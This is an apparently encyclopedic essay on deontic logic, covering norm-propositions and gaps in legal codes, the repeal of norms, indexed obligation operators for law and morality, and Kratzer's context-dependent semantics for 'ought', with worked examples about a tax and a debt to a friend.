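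Suppose the tax authority has required you to pay the tax but has never considered private debts. Its rulings are compatible with many worlds, including two worlds, u and v, that have different norms.

| World | Good worlds from there | p: you pay the tax | q: you repay your friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | w1 | obligatory | obligatory |
| v | w2 | obligatory | forbidden |

Op is true at both u and v, and we assume it is also true at every other world compatible with the rulings, so the authority makes paying the tax obligatory. But Pq is false at v, so the authority has not permitted you to repay your friend, and O¬q is false at u, so it has not prohibited you from doing so either. This gap in the code appears only in the norm-propositions. There is no gap at u or v taken separately, because SDL makes every act either permitted or forbidden at each world.

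The semantics thus distinguishes silence from permission, which SDL by itself does not. If the authority had declared private debts to be your own affair, both repaying and not repaying would be permitted in every world compatible with its rulings. A later ban on repayment would contradict that explicit permission, but it would be consistent with silence, since it would only rule out worlds like u. Strong permission also behaves unusually with "or". In the original example, where the authority is silent, it strongly permits you to repay or not repay your friend, because that is permitted in every compatible world, but it strongly permits neither on its own.

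Suppose that one statute requires you to pay the tax and another, which the legislators had forgotten, requires you not to. Some people take cases like this to refute axiom D, but Alchourrón answers that they refute only its counterpart for norm-propositions. NOp and NO¬p can both be true, even though Op and O¬p can't. He calls it "a regrettable situation, but not an impossible one" when a legislature has both required and prohibited something, and adds that lawyers know how often this happens.

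In Åqvist's system, however, contradictory rulings still cause a problem. By axiom D, there is no world where Op and O¬p are both true, so no world is compatible with the authority's rulings, and every statement that begins with N is trivially true. It follows that the authority makes it obligatory to repay your friend, and also obligatory not to, without having ruled on either. This is the earlier problem with contradictory codes, where an empty set of good worlds made everything obligatory, except that it now affects N instead of O. That is some progress, since what you ought to do, as opposed to what the authority has laid down, remains consistent. But the result is still implausible, because one contradiction in a tax code doesn't make the code regulate friendship.

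Åqvist also considers a system without N, in which obligation, prohibition and both kinds of permission according to an authority are basic. He proves that it has exactly the theorems one gets by defining these notions with N, O and P. An advantage of defining them is that O means the same in "you ought to pay the tax" and in "according to the authority, you ought to pay the tax".

If at least one world is compatible with the rulings, and the same things are obligatory in all such worlds, there can be no gaps or contradictions, and norm-propositions behave just like norms. Woleński's codes always meet these conditions, because he requires X to be consistent and counts whatever X doesn't forbid as permitted. That is why his deontic sentences satisfy SDL, though not every set of decisions by a legislature would. Von Wright eventually treated completeness and consistency as demands on codes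 rather than truths of logic, in a passage quoted in *Metanormative Principles and Norm Governed Social Interaction* (Žarnić and Bašić 2014).

Hilpinen nevertheless defends a single logic, because he thinks the official and the travel guide express the same proposition, that drivers must keep to the right. The official's utterance makes the proposition true, while the guide's is true if it fits the existing rules. This explains well how a report can be accurate, but it makes the forgotten statute harder to handle. If both statutes make their propositions true, Op and O¬p are both true relative to one system, and D is false. Hilpinen would have to say that one of the statutes failed to create a norm, or else give up D. He leaves the question of when a legal norm is valid to legal philosophy, so his account alone doesn't settle the matter.

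Alchourrón's result doesn't solve Jørgensen's dilemma either. As Rodríguez points out, Alchourrón assumes that norms have a logic and then shows that norm-propositions have a different one. Rodríguez adds a dilemma for people who want only a logic of norm-propositions. If a code contains only the norms that somebody has issued, ordinary logic is enough to describe it. If it also contains whatever follows from them, a logic of norms is needed to determine what follows. Woleński can reply that his function uses only the ordinary truth and falsity of p and q to determine which further sentences are true relative to the code. But this reply works only if obligation amounts to what full compliance involves, an interpretation that not everyone accepts.

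### Repealing a norm

Passing from norms to worlds also loses information. Suppose one code has two separate norms, "pay the tax" and "repay your friend", and another has the single norm "pay the tax and repay your friend". Woleński's function gives both codes the same good world, w1, so the same things are obligatory under them. But if the authority repeals one norm, the first code still contains the other, while the second code has no norms left.

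Žarnić and Bašić borrow their definition of repeal from the theory of belief revision. To repeal p is to keep a part of the code that doesn't imply p and is as large as possible, so that restoring any removed norm would make it imply p again. If we write each norm as the sentence it requires to be true, we get the following good worlds.

| What the authority repeals | Two norms: p, q | One norm: p ∧ q |
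|---|---|---|
| Nothing | w1 | w1 |
| p | w1, w3 | w1, w2, w3, w4 |
| p ∧ q | either w1, w2 or w1, w3 | w1, w2, w3, w4 |

If the authority repeals the duty to pay the tax, the code with two norms still requires you to repay your friend. The other code no longer requires anything, because its only norm, the conjunction, implied the duty to pay the tax. A court might well decide that the duty to repay your friend survives under that code too. But it would then be treating the conjunction as two norms, and it could not tell from w1 whether that was right.

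The last row of the table shows a different difficulty. If you are no longer required to make both payments, one of the two separate norms has to go, and logic doesn't determine which. Alchourrón and his colleague Eugenio Bulygin studied this problem in legislation. In *Sobre el concepto de orden jurídico*, they explain that enacting a norm always has a definite result, even when it includes more than the norm itself. Suppose a code requires p and permits r provided that p and q are both permitted. If the legislature then makes q obligatory, r becomes permitted, although neither the old code nor the new norm implies this by itself. Repealing a norm, however, can leave several alternative codes.

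The usual cause is a clause at the end of a statute that repeals all conflicting provisions without naming them. Alchourrón and Bulygin think lawyers have overlooked the problem because considerations of justice or convenience generally favour one of the alternatives. They mention that the Austrian chancellery advised against such clauses in its 1970 drafting guidelines, but gave no reason.

Fewer problems arise when a legislature repeals a norm by name. Žarnić and Bašić show that if no norm in a code follows from the rest, repealing one removes it and leaves the others. This gives some reason for Woleński's requirement that the obligations in X be independent. Without independence, a judge may have to choose which other norms to give up, and Žarnić and Bašić observe that the judge then becomes a legislator.

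The same asymmetry appears for worlds alone. According to Hilpinen, a command shrinks the set of acceptable worlds and a permission enlarges it. When the authority commands p, you remove every world where p is false. But suppose w1 is the only good world, and the authority permits you to leave the tax unpaid. You could add w3, where you still repay your friend, or w4, where you don't, or both. If the code has two separate norms, adding w3 alone seems right, but you can't tell that from the original set, {w1}.

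Two codes may be distinct even if they require exactly the same things. Hilpinen counts them as distinct if they are based on different utterances. For example, two towns might adopt the same tax rule word for word, but if one repealed it, people in the other would still have to pay.

Jarmużek and colleagues suggest keeping some of the missing information by giving each world a list of the sentences related to the code. Their main concern is that something may be true in every good world without being a duty. On their semantics, A is obligatory if, in every good world, it is both true and on the list, and permitted if, in some good world, it is true or not on the list. So there is no obligation to pay the tax or not pay it if the list omits that sentence.

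It can also distinguish the two codes in the example. For the first, we list p, q and their negations, and for the second, only p ∧ q and its negation. Paying the tax is then obligatory under the first code but not under the second. But the second code now permits you to leave the tax unpaid, because ¬p is not on its list, even though it still requires you to make both payments. It is simpler to let the good worlds determine what is obligatory and to keep the code on record for when someone wants to change it.

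## One system of good worlds for each moral or legal code

Most people live under several codes. Woleński can describe each of them, but his language has only one O, so no single sentence can express that the law requires something morality leaves optional. The obvious remedy is to give each code its own operator and its own good worlds. The sentence "legally you ought to pay the tax, but morally you need not" is then true or false at a world.

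### The indexed family

A model for this language has four parts:

- a non-empty set W of worlds, which all the codes share
- a set of indices, one for each code
- for each index i, a function G_i that assigns to every world w a non-empty set G_i(w), the worlds that are good by code i from the standpoint of w
- a truth value for each sentence letter at each world

The truth conditions are the familiar ones with an index attached:

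O_i A is true at w if A is true at every world in G_i(w).

P_i A is true at w if A is true at one or more worlds in G_i(w).

With a single index, this is the semantics of SDL. With several, only the good worlds vary from code to code, so a lawyer and a moralist can still agree on whether you paid the tax at w2, which is a question of fact. The definition doesn't specify where G_i comes from. It can come from a list of norms, through Woleński's function, or from a utilitarian's ranking.

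Every law of SDL, including agglomeration and inheritance, holds within each index. For example, O_i(A → B) and O_i A imply O_i B, and O_i A rules out O_i ¬A. The earlier proofs apply unchanged because each concerns a single set of good worlds.

The proofs fail when the indices differ. Suppose the law requires p → q and morality requires p, so O_L(p → q) and O_M p are true. Then p → q is true at all the legally good worlds and p is true at all the morally good ones, but there may be no world that is good in both ways, and neither code has to require q.

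In the four-world example, if each code has the same good worlds from every standpoint, there are fifteen possible sets of good worlds for the law and fifteen for morality, which gives 225 combinations. The principle O_L p → O_M p is false in 36 of them. In nine of those 36, O_L p and O_M ¬p are both true, so the law requires you to pay the tax and morality forbids it. Axiom D allows this because it applies to each index separately.

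Some sentences with mixed indices are theorems, but only for uninteresting reasons. Necessitation makes every theorem obligatory under every code, including theorems about other codes. For example, O_M(O_L p → P_L p) is a theorem. If M is morality and L is the law, it means that morally, it ought to be that if the law requires you to pay the tax, it also permits you to. The formula would still be a theorem if M were any other code, such as the rules of a chess club.

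Anyone who thinks that two codes are connected has to add the connection as an axiom. One candidate is that whatever is legally obligatory is morally obligatory:

O_L A → O_M A

Whatever is legally obligatory is also morally obligatory exactly when every morally good world is also legally good, that is, when G_M(w) is a subset of G_L(w) for every world w. To see why this condition is needed, suppose some world v is morally good but not legally good from the standpoint of w. Let A be true at exactly the worlds in G_L(w). Then A is legally obligatory at w, but it is not morally obligatory there because it is false at v.

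The axiom O_L p → O_M p, which makes every legal duty a moral duty, is probably too strong. Castañeda (1975) observes in *The Good Society and the Complexity of the Structure of Morality* that some moral rules endorse the duties that other institutions impose, while others require people to change or destroy an institution. A moral rule that endorses the tax law supports the axiom for the duties in that law. But if the law requires people to return runaway slaves, the axiom implies that they have a moral duty to do so. A more careful axiom would cover only some laws, and choosing them requires moral argument.

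### Three codes

For a third code in the running example, suppose your household can afford one payment this month and has a rule that you make exactly one.

| Index | Code | What it requires | Good worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | the law | you pay the tax | w1, w2 |
| M | morality | you repay your friend | w1, w3 |
| H | the household rule | you make exactly one of the payments | w2, w3 |

Each set is the same from every standpoint, so the status of a sentence doesn't depend on which of the four worlds is actual.

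| Sentence | Law | Morality | Household rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | obligatory | optional | optional |
| q | optional | obligatory | optional |
| p ∧ q | optional | optional | forbidden |
| p ∨ q | obligatory | obligatory | obligatory |

The household's rule about the two payments doesn't show up in the rows for p and q, only in compound sentences such as O_H(p → ¬q) and O_H(¬p → q). A list of acts marked as required, forbidden or optional therefore doesn't always describe a code completely.

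The following sentence mixes all three codes:

O_L p ∧ O_M q ∧ O_H ¬(p ∧ q)

The indexed conjunction is true at every world, since each conjunct is true of its own set of good worlds. If you delete the indices, you get Op ∧ Oq ∧ O¬(p ∧ q), which is inconsistent in SDL, because agglomeration turns the first two conjuncts into O(p ∧ q) and D then excludes the third. With the indices, agglomeration doesn't apply, because each obligation belongs to a different code. This shows only that the three codes can be described together without contradiction, not that you can obey them all.

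Other sentences combine codes with facts. At w3, where you have repaid your friend but not paid the tax, the sentence ¬p ∧ O_L p ∧ P_M ¬p is true. You have broken the law without doing anything this moral code forbids.

One code's operator can also appear inside another's. O_M(O_L p → p) means that morally, you ought to pay the tax if the law requires you to. This is false in the example because w3 is morally good even though you break the law there. Morality in the example concerns only debts to friends.

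It is therefore surprising that O_M O_L p is true. Read literally, it means that morally, the law ought to require you to pay the tax, and a moral code that concerns only private debts shouldn't imply this. The sentence is true because the example gives the law the same good worlds whichever world we start from, so the law requires the tax at every world, including all the morally good ones. To avoid this result, we have to let the law's good worlds vary from one world to another.

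### The code in force and the code applied

Whether the bareheaded cyclist in the top-hat example has broken the law depends on whether we judge by the norms of the cyclist's world or by ours. Schwarz thinks both perspectives make sense and associates each with its own logic.

If one judges each world by the norms in force there, the logic is SDL. If one applies the same norms to every world and takes the same worlds to be good from each, the logic is KD45, which adds two axioms to SDL:

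- 4: OA → OOA
- 5: PA → OPA

According to Uzquiano, axiom 4 requires any norm in force at a world to remain in force at the worlds that are good from its standpoint, and one way to satisfy axiom 5 is for those good worlds to have no new norms. If both conditions hold, the norms are the same at a world and at the worlds that are good from its standpoint, which he finds implausible for the familiar types of obligation.

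Axiom 5 can fail even when everyone accepts a single moral code. In another of Schwarz's examples, Amy ought to promise her help either to Betty or to Carla, and she would be obligated to help whichever one she promised. So it ought to be that Amy is obligated to help one of them. But she makes neither promise, so she isn't obligated to help either. This couldn't happen if the good worlds were the same from every standpoint. "Amy is obligated to help Betty" would then be true at every world or at none, so any obligation she has in a good world would be one she already has. The obligations that the code gives people depend on what they have promised, even though the code itself stays the same.

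With an indexed family, there is no need to choose between the two perspectives, because each can have its own index. Take four worlds that differ in their law and in whether anyone keeps slaves:

| World | Law in force there | Does anyone keep slaves? |
|---|---|---|
| a | forbids slavery | no |
| b | forbids slavery | yes |
| c | permits slavery | yes |
| d | permits slavery | no |

Our world resembles b, since slavery is illegal but persists. Let L stand for the law in force at each world. From the standpoint of a and b, the legally good worlds are a and d, where nobody keeps slaves. From the standpoint of c and d, where slavery is legal, all four worlds are legally good. Let U stand for our own law applied everywhere. Under U, the good worlds are a and d from every standpoint.

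Let s be "someone keeps slaves". At c, P_L s and O_U ¬s are both true. A historian who writes that slavery was lawful in such a society is using L, and a reader who replies that it violates our law is using U, so they don't contradict each other.

The law in force is also what people criticise when they call for reform. Suppose a is the only morally good world, from every standpoint. Then O_M ¬s and O_M O_L ¬s are both true at c, which means that, morally, nobody ought to keep slaves and the law ought to forbid it. If d were also morally good, O_M ¬s would still be true but O_M O_L ¬s would be false. Keeping slaves would then be morally wrong, but the law would not be morally required to forbid it. This difference can't be expressed with the index U. Since O_U ¬s is true at every world, O_M O_U ¬s is true on any moral code, just as O_M O_L p was in the tax example.

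If the law varies between worlds, it complicates moral duties that depend on it. Suppose morality requires people to obey their local traffic law, and the law here requires driving on the left. Some morally good worlds have a law that requires driving on the right, and people there obey it. "You drive on the left" is false at those worlds, so it isn't morally obligatory, though one would expect it to be. Only a weaker claim follows, that morally you ought to drive on the left if the law requires it.

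We can recover the missing duty by requiring the good worlds to share certain facts with ours. Schwarz argues for such a requirement using the case of someone walking past a drowning baby. The passer-by ought to save the baby, but in many worlds without any wrongdoing the baby never fell in. He therefore counts a world as good only if the relevant circumstances are the same there. If the traffic law is one of these circumstances, then in all the morally good worlds the law requires driving on the left and people do so. But O_M O_L ¬s would then be false at c, because slavery is legal in every world with the same law as c. No single choice of circumstances suits both the driver and the legislator, because only the driver has to treat the law as given.

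### Earlier versions of the idea

The philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda indexed every ought to a context, such as the rules of a social club, a country's legal system or a moral code. He thought it uninformative to call an action obligatory without specifying the context, as Kapitan (1984) reports in *Castañeda's Dystopia*. For Castañeda, a context consists of some agents, their ends, the facts of their situation and the laws of nature. An action is obligatory for someone in that context if their doing it follows from the facts and laws together with the assumption that the agents achieve their ends.

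For example, suppose your household aims to have enough money for the rent, and making both payments would leave too little. These facts and the assumption that the household has enough for the rent imply that you don't make both payments. So relative to the household's aim, you ought not to make both. The good worlds here are those where the facts are as they are and the household achieves its aim.

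Castañeda's theory differs from the indexed family in what the operator applies to. He distinguished the proposition that you pay the tax, which is true or false, from what someone endorses in telling you to pay it, which is neither. He called contents of the second type "practitions", applied "ought" to them, and evaluated them for legitimacy instead of truth. But Kapitan's account defines a practition's legitimacy by whether the corresponding proposition follows from the context, so sets of worlds can still provide most of the semantics.

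Kapitan objects to Castañeda's account of oughts that have no index. On that account, an unqualified ought, such as "everything considered, you ought to repay your debt", depends on an "absolute" context, which harmonises the ends of the people concerned while changing their highest ends as little as possible. Kapitan imagines a society of Masters and Slaves in which everyone is content, because the Slaves have learned to think themselves fit only for slavery. One Slave, Harmonious, dusts his master's library. If he read the books, he would come to want a just society and would very likely succeed in creating one, but neither he nor anyone else wants him to read them. Castañeda's theory therefore implies that it is wrong, everything considered, for Harmonious to read the books. Kapitan replies that any acceptable standard should at least permit actions that would end a system of slavery.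 He adds that Castañeda's simpler 1983 definition of legitimacy has the same consequence.

The objection does not affect the indexed oughts. Harmonious ought not to read the books relative to the ends that everyone in this society shares, but he may read them relative to our morality. Both claims can be true, and a problem arises only when we treat an ought relative to one index as the unqualified ought. The example also shows that the distinction between a code in force and a code applied is as important for morality as for law. The Slaves accept the morality in force, but their acceptance gives it no authority over anyone who judges their society by a different morality.

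Hsiu-hwang Ho's thesis instead indexes the obligation operator to a set of moral rules and gives it a Hintikka-style semantics. Ho also requires the sentence after O to specify an agent, a time and a place, and argues that some moral codes need quantifiers, which the propositional language of SDL lacks. A rule that everyone repay their friends is an example, since the letters p and q cover only your own payments.

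In computer science, *On the Logic of Normative Systems* (2007), by Ågotnes, van der Hoek and colleagues, starts from a logic of branching time, which has one quantifier for all paths into the future and another for some path. The paper replaces these quantifiers with operators O_n and P_n, for what is obligatory or permitted "in the context of normative system n", and gives a complete set of axioms. Because the operators still range over paths, the logic can describe how events unfold, which matters for rules with deadlines.

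Åqvist, following Alchourrón and Bulygin, attaches the index to the operator N, which represents what an authority has laid down, and leaves O without one. This version distinguishes silence from express permission, a difference that O_i and P_i cannot express.

### What remains unsettled

The indexed family partly answers the underdetermination objection. Let B be the index for your own benefit. In the earlier case where law and self-interest have the same good worlds, O_L p and O_B p have the same truth value. But O_L p ↔ O_B p is not a theorem, because the two sets of good worlds differ in other models. So the logic distinguishes the two meanings even when they happen to agree.

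The theorems don't determine what makes L the index for the law, since they all still hold if the good worlds for L and M are swapped. The result isn't absurd either, because many legal systems do enforce private debts. Schwarz also suggests using subscripts for different people. If Amy has promised to play with Betty and Betty has promised not to play with Amy, the subscripts keep their obligations apart. The formula O_1 p ∧ O_2 ¬p alone therefore doesn't show whether the indices stand for two codes or for two people under the same code.

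Castañeda's 1975 paper explains this by arguing that "ought" in "you ought morally to pay" has the same general meaning as in any other normative sentence, and that the adverb adds the reference to morality. A full account therefore needs a theory of "ought" and a separate theory of "morally". He also holds that every system of moral rules has the general structure that deontic logic studies. On this view, the truth condition for O_i belongs to the theory of "ought", and the index has to be filled in by a theory of law or morality.

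It seems hard to define a moral index by a formal property. Castañeda lists several features of morality, among them that it covers more actions than any other code and that people can use it to criticise other codes. A code that covers more actions would presumably have fewer good worlds, but a monastery's timetable might settle more of a person's day than morality does. Moral criticism of the law can be expressed as O_M O_L ¬s, but O_L O_M ¬s is just as well formed, and a government might enact a law about what morality people should have. Castañeda's other features, which include a concern with people's highest ends and a limit on required self-sacrifice, depend on what the norms are about, which can't be determined from a set of worlds alone. He also allows for different moralities, so there may be many moral indices with no good worlds in common.

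Indexing does not resolve the paradoxes of deontic logic. Uzquiano derives Ross's paradox and the Good Samaritan from the weak logic K, without axiom D, and each O_i obeys K. If the law requires you to post a letter, then by K it also requires you to post it or burn it, and the same holds for morality and the household rule.

Dividing one code into two does not avoid the Good Samaritan paradox. Suppose index 1 covers the ban on assault and index 2 covers the duty to help victims. If a is "someone assaults the man" and h is "you help him as the victim of an assault", then O_1 ¬a and O_2 h no longer contradict each other. But h still entails a, so O_2 a is true, which means code 2 requires that someone assault the man. The division is also artificial, since the same morality contains both norms.

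A better repair gives each code a ranking of worlds instead of a set. Uzquiano compares the duty to help with conditional probability. It may be unlikely that Smith is robbed and Jones helps him, but likely that Jones helps him given that Smith is robbed. Schwarz's version of the ranking semantics is easy to index to codes. All codes share one relation that determines which worlds are open, meaning that people can still bring them about. O_i A is true if A is true at the open worlds that are highest in code i's ranking. After an assault, every open world contains the assault, and in the morally best of them you also help the victim.

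Under this repair, whatever nobody can change is obligatory by every code, because if A is true at every open world, it is true at the best open worlds by any ranking. After the assault, for example, law and morality both count as requiring that it took place. This result is harmless if O_i is meant to guide choices that people still have, but it is not what anyone means by saying that the law requires something.

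Codes can also conflict because of the circumstances they share. If you can afford only one payment, and each code ranks its good worlds above the rest, the best open world is w2 according to the law and w3 according to morality. O_L p and O_M ¬p are then both true, even though this moral code contains no norm against paying taxes.

To apply the semantics, we must also already know where one code ends and another begins. Castañeda calls each promise a complete normative system by itself. If so, two promises to two friends need two indices, and no index requires you to keep both. If one index covers all your promises, agglomeration makes it obligatory to keep both, even though you have promised the same things. A similar problem arises with the forgotten tax statute. If two statutes contradict each other, giving each its own index prevents everything from becoming obligatory, but then no operator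 expresses what the tax law as a whole requires, which is what a taxpayer would ask a lawyer.

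## The view that context decides which worlds count as good

People seldom say which kind of "ought" they mean. An accountant can tell a client "you ought to pay this tax by April" without adding "legally". Most linguists explain this with a theory that Angelika Kratzer has developed since the 1970s. In this theory, "ought" has one incomplete meaning, and context supplies the rest. Carr (2016), in *Deontic Modals*, treats the theory as the benchmark for the field, and Kaufmann (2026), in *Priority modality*, still describes it as the standard approach.

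### Two gaps in the meaning of "ought"

Kratzer (1977), in *What 'must' and 'can' must and can mean*, defined "must" and "can" in terms of logical consequence. "You must pay" is true if your paying follows from a set of propositions that context supplies, such as the content of the law. "You can pay" is true if your paying is compatible with that set. But contradictory propositions imply everything, so one forgotten statute that contradicts another law would again make everything obligatory.

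Her later version, which she revised in *The Notional Category of Modality* (2012), separates facts from ideals. For each world w, context supplies two sets of propositions:

- the modal base f(w), which contains the relevant circumstances
- the ordering source g(w), which contains the ideals, such as what the law or morality asks for at w

Call a world open if all the circumstances in f(w) hold there. The ideals then rank the open worlds:

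u is at least as good as v if every ideal in g(w) that is true at v is also true at u.

The good worlds are the open worlds that no other open world ranks above, and "you ought to pay" is true at w if you pay in all of them. (This common formulation ignores the possibility of Lewis's endless series of better and better worlds.) The encyclopedia article *Modality and Language* illustrates the two gaps with the claim that Robin has to pay a fine for double parking, which is false if Robin didn't double park or if the bylaws don't require a fine.

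In the running example, suppose all four worlds are open. The legal ideals contain only p, and the moral ideals contain only q.

| Ideals | Ranking | Good worlds | "You ought to pay the tax" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law: {p} | w1 and w2 above w3 and w4 | w1, w2 | true |
| Morality: {q} | w1 and w3 above w2 and w4 | w1, w3 | false |

The sentence is false in the second row because you don't pay the tax at w3. "Ought" means the same in both rows, and only the ideals differ.

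A set of ideals contains more information than the good worlds it produces. Woleński's function gave the two norms p and q the same good world as the single norm p ∧ q, but Kratzer's ranking can distinguish the two codes. Suppose you can afford only one payment, which rules out w1. With the ideals {p, q}, w2 and w3 each rank above w4 but not above each other, so you ought to make at least one payment. With {p ∧ q}, none of the remaining worlds satisfies the only ideal, so all three tie and you are permitted to make neither payment.

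Contradictory ideals also cause fewer problems than before. Suppose one statute requires you to pay the tax, another forbids it and a third requires you to repay your friend. With all four worlds open again, the ideals are {p, ¬p, q} and the good worlds are w1 and w3. You ought to repay your friend, and the contradiction doesn't make everything obligatory. But paying the tax is then optional, whereas a lawyer might insist that the law both requires and forbids it. As Kaufmann notes, some sentences that report conflicting obligations do seem true, and the standard semantics still can't make them true.

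### One meaning for many standards

The strongest argument for the theory is the number of standards people use. Carr gives the example "Jochen could drink whiskey". This may be true if the topic is federal law, because Jochen has just turned 21, and false if it is the rules of the rehab clinic where he is staying. If "could" were ambiguous, it would need separate meanings for federal law, the clinic's rules, the laws of Connecticut, the laws of Massachusetts and, in Kaufmann's example, the house rules at Ned's. No speaker could learn such a list of meanings, yet everyone understands a new set of house rules at once.

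If "ought" were ambiguous, it would also be a coincidence that so many languages use one word for the same range of standards, and that the word behaves the same way in larger sentences whichever standard applies. Carr compares "all the students made it to the midterm", where context determines whether the speaker means the students in the class or in the whole university, but nobody concludes that "all" is ambiguous. Speakers can clarify "all the students" by adding "in this class", and "ought" by adding "according to Connecticut State Law".

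Such a phrase has the same function as the index in O_L. The indexed operators include the standard in the formula, so O_L p ∧ O_M ¬p shows that two codes are involved. In Kratzer's semantics, both halves of "you ought to pay and you ought not to" contain the same "ought", so the sentence is consistent only if the context changes between them. Indices suit logicians, who want to see everything an inference depends on, but context better explains how people use "ought" without indices.

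The standard can even vary within one sentence. "Exactly two children have to win" makes sense for a race with only one winner if two children's parents each insist that their own child win. The ideals must then change with the child, as if the sentence contained a variable for "this child's parents". Neither a single index for the whole sentence nor a single set of ideals fixed in advance by the conversation could represent this.

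There are limits on what context can supply, though. Skibra (2020), in *Some Constraints on Contextualism About Modals*, argues that the usual version of the theory allows far too many readings. One of Kaufmann's examples shows how grammar can rule some out. Two neighbours who dislike fences but whose city requires one can say "we need to put up a fence". They can't as easily say "we need a fence", because that sentence suggests that having one is their own goal. Some languages also have words that express only one type of standard, so a single flexible meaning seems less likely to be universal across human languages. The theory can handle these words by restricting which ideals each one accepts, but this makes it somewhat less elegant.

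"Ought" and "must" aren't quite interchangeable either. "Ian should rescue an abandoned dog, but he doesn't have to" is fine, but "Ian has to rescue one, but it's not as if he should" is not. Carr describes a proposal by the linguists Kai von Fintel and Sabine Iatridou, on which "must" concerns all the good worlds and "ought" concerns only those that rank best among them by a second set of ideals. If the law comes first and morality second, the good worlds are w1 and w2, and w1 is morally better. So you must pay the tax, and you ought to repay your friend but don't have to.

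### Disagreement between people with different standards

If one person says you ought to pay the tax, meaning legally, and another denies it, meaning morally, both can be right. They will stop arguing once they notice that they mean different things. The view that context decides which worlds count as good has trouble with disputes that continue even after both people notice this.

Björkholm (2025), in *Moral Disagreement and the Question Under Discussion*, uses the example of a conservative and a progressive who disagree about whether abortion is wrong. If "wrong" picks out one property, F, by the conservative's norms and another, G, by the progressive's, then the conservative asserts that abortion is F, the progressive asserts that it isn't G, and both may be correct. Björkholm compares this with two other cases. If I say "I am tired" and you say "I am not tired", nobody thinks we disagree.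 If we argue about whether Jim is tall, and you mean tall for a twelve-year-old while I mean tall for a grown man, the argument ends when we explain what we mean. The argument about abortion doesn't end that way, which suggests that "wrong" isn't sensitive to context in the way that "I" and "tall" are.

The intuition is less uniform than this suggests. Björkholm cites studies in which people were less inclined to say that only one side could be right when the two sides came from different cultures, and even less inclined when one side was an extraterrestrial. But even people who allow that both sides could be right usually think the two sides are discussing the same thing.

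The usual reply, according to Finlay (2023), is that people can disagree without asserting incompatible propositions. Philosophers have looked for the conflict in several other places, including attitudes. The conservative wants people to reject abortion and the progressive wants them to accept it, so they can't both get their way. Teresa Marques objects that conflicting attitudes needn't amount to a disagreement. An intention to stop smoking conflicts with an intention to have a cigarette if one person has both, but not if two people have one each. Björnsson and Finlay (2010), in *Metaethical Contextualism Defended*, defend the view that "ought" has open places for context to fill. *Disagreeing about 'Ought'* (2014) grants that they can explain how advice connects with deliberation, but argues that they can't explain how people report disagreements, either within one context or across several.

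David Plunkett and Timothy Sundell argue that when people with different standards disagree, they may be negotiating how to use the word "wrong". Bolinger (2020) argues that this is the best description of disputes about "ought" between uncooperative speakers, whatever the right semantics is, and that such disputes therefore give some support to the context view. Björkholm objects to Plunkett and Sundell that people who argue about abortion don't seem to be arguing about a word. Björkholm adds that if these people disagree about how they *ought* to use the word, the original problem returns, since they may have different standards for that "ought" too.

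Her own answer is that the two speakers share a question. "Is abortion wrong?" is opaque, meaning that its possible answers include both "abortion is F" and "abortion is G", among others. Each speaker offers one of these as a complete answer and rejects the other's, so the question stays open. This explains why neither thinks the other has changed the subject. But something has to explain why these propositions answer the same question and "abortion is expensive", say, does not. If F and G qualify because someone might let them guide their conduct, the dispute seems to be about which property *should* guide it, and the account again contains an "ought" that needs explaining.

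Relativists change the account of truth instead. In Carr's example, Walker thinks a friend should cross Chicago on foot because the walk is beautiful, and Elle thinks the friend should take the train because it is faster. On one form of relativism, they are discussing one proposition, that the friend should walk, which is true as assessed by Walker and false as assessed by Elle. But each can consistently grant that the other's judgement is correct by the other's standards, so it isn't obvious what they gain by continuing to argue.

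A simpler way to preserve the disagreement is to say that, for moral uses, context always supplies whatever morality in fact requires, just as it can supply whatever the law in fact requires. Kratzer's semantics allows this because it doesn't require a speaker's ideals to be the speaker's own opinions. The conservative and the progressive would then be using the same ideals and disagreeing about what they are, like two lawyers who disagree about a statute. This works only if there is one morality for both to talk about, so it relies on the one-standard view that context was supposed to make unnecessary.

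### Sentences that come out trivially true

Beebe (2017), in *Kratzer Semantics*, argues that "we must do the right things" is provably necessary in this semantics. This would follow if the right things are whatever you do in every good world, because you then do all of them in every good world, whichever ideals context supplies. Beebe welcomes the result but concedes that, since it is purely formal, it doesn't show which things are right.

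Someone who says this in earnest may still be saying something, because the sentence is trivial only if we interpret "must" and "right" by the same ideals. At a board meeting about profits, "must" may concern what makes the most money while "right" concerns morality. The sentence is then false unless the directors behave morally in all the most profitable worlds open to them. A speaker may also use it to get the board to adopt a different standard.

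A related but less welcome result of Kratzer's theory is that "if you cheat at Battleship, you ought to cheat at Battleship" is automatically true. The if-clause narrows the open worlds to those where it is true, so you cheat in every world that remains. One remedy is to require that the open worlds include some where you cheat and some where you don't. This kind of requirement also blocks the inference from "you ought to rescue an abandoned dog" to "there ought to be abandoned dogs". But it makes every sentence of the form "if p, it ought to be that p" unacceptable, and Carr gives one that could be true. Rita is a gentle person who gets angry only with very good reason, so if she is angry, she ought to be. Some linguists reply that the if-clause can restrict a second, unpronounced "must" without narrowing the open worlds for "ought". Carr thinks problem cases remain.

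### Standards that the speaker can't state

A tourist can say "I may have to pay a city tax" without knowing what the local law requires. The theory allows for this because g is a function from worlds to ideals. At each world that might be the actual one, g gives whatever the city's law requires there, so the tourist can still refer to the law.

Listing the ideals is hard even for a lawyer. Kaufmann discusses an objection by Fabrice Nauze, who points out that actual laws already contain deontic words. The Dutch tobacco act reads "it is forbidden to sell tobacco products to persons under 16". That sentence can't be the ideal if ideals are supposed to explain what "forbidden" means, so the ideal has to be the proposition that nobody sells tobacco to people under 16. Most rules are easy to translate this way, and Kaufmann doesn't consider the objection fatal, but it means that someone has to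 understand the law before putting it into the model.

How the list of ideals is written also affects how worlds are ranked. *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* shows this with the Miners Puzzle. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, you can't tell which, and water is rising. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one saves nobody, and blocking neither saves nine. If the ideals are "at least nine survive" and "at least ten survive", worlds where all ten live rank highest. If the ideals are instead "exactly nine survive", "exactly ten survive" and "exactly none survive", a world where ten live ranks no higher than one where none do.

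Even with the sensible list, the theory gives the wrong answer. In the highest-ranked worlds you block the shaft the miners are in, but most people think you ought to block neither. Fabrizio Cariani, Magdalena Kaufmann and Stefan Kaufmann therefore add a third gap, for the actions you can choose between. Worlds where you block shaft A count as equally good wherever the miners are, and each action is judged by its worst outcome. Kaufmann has since pointed out a difficulty with building in this cautious rule. Two people can agree on the facts, the options and the aim of saving lives, and one can still argue against gambling by saying "we ought to block neither". If caution were part of the meaning of "ought", they would have nothing to argue about. Cariani and colleagues reply that the rule can remain flexible, but then context has to supply it, and these two people haven't agreed on a rule.

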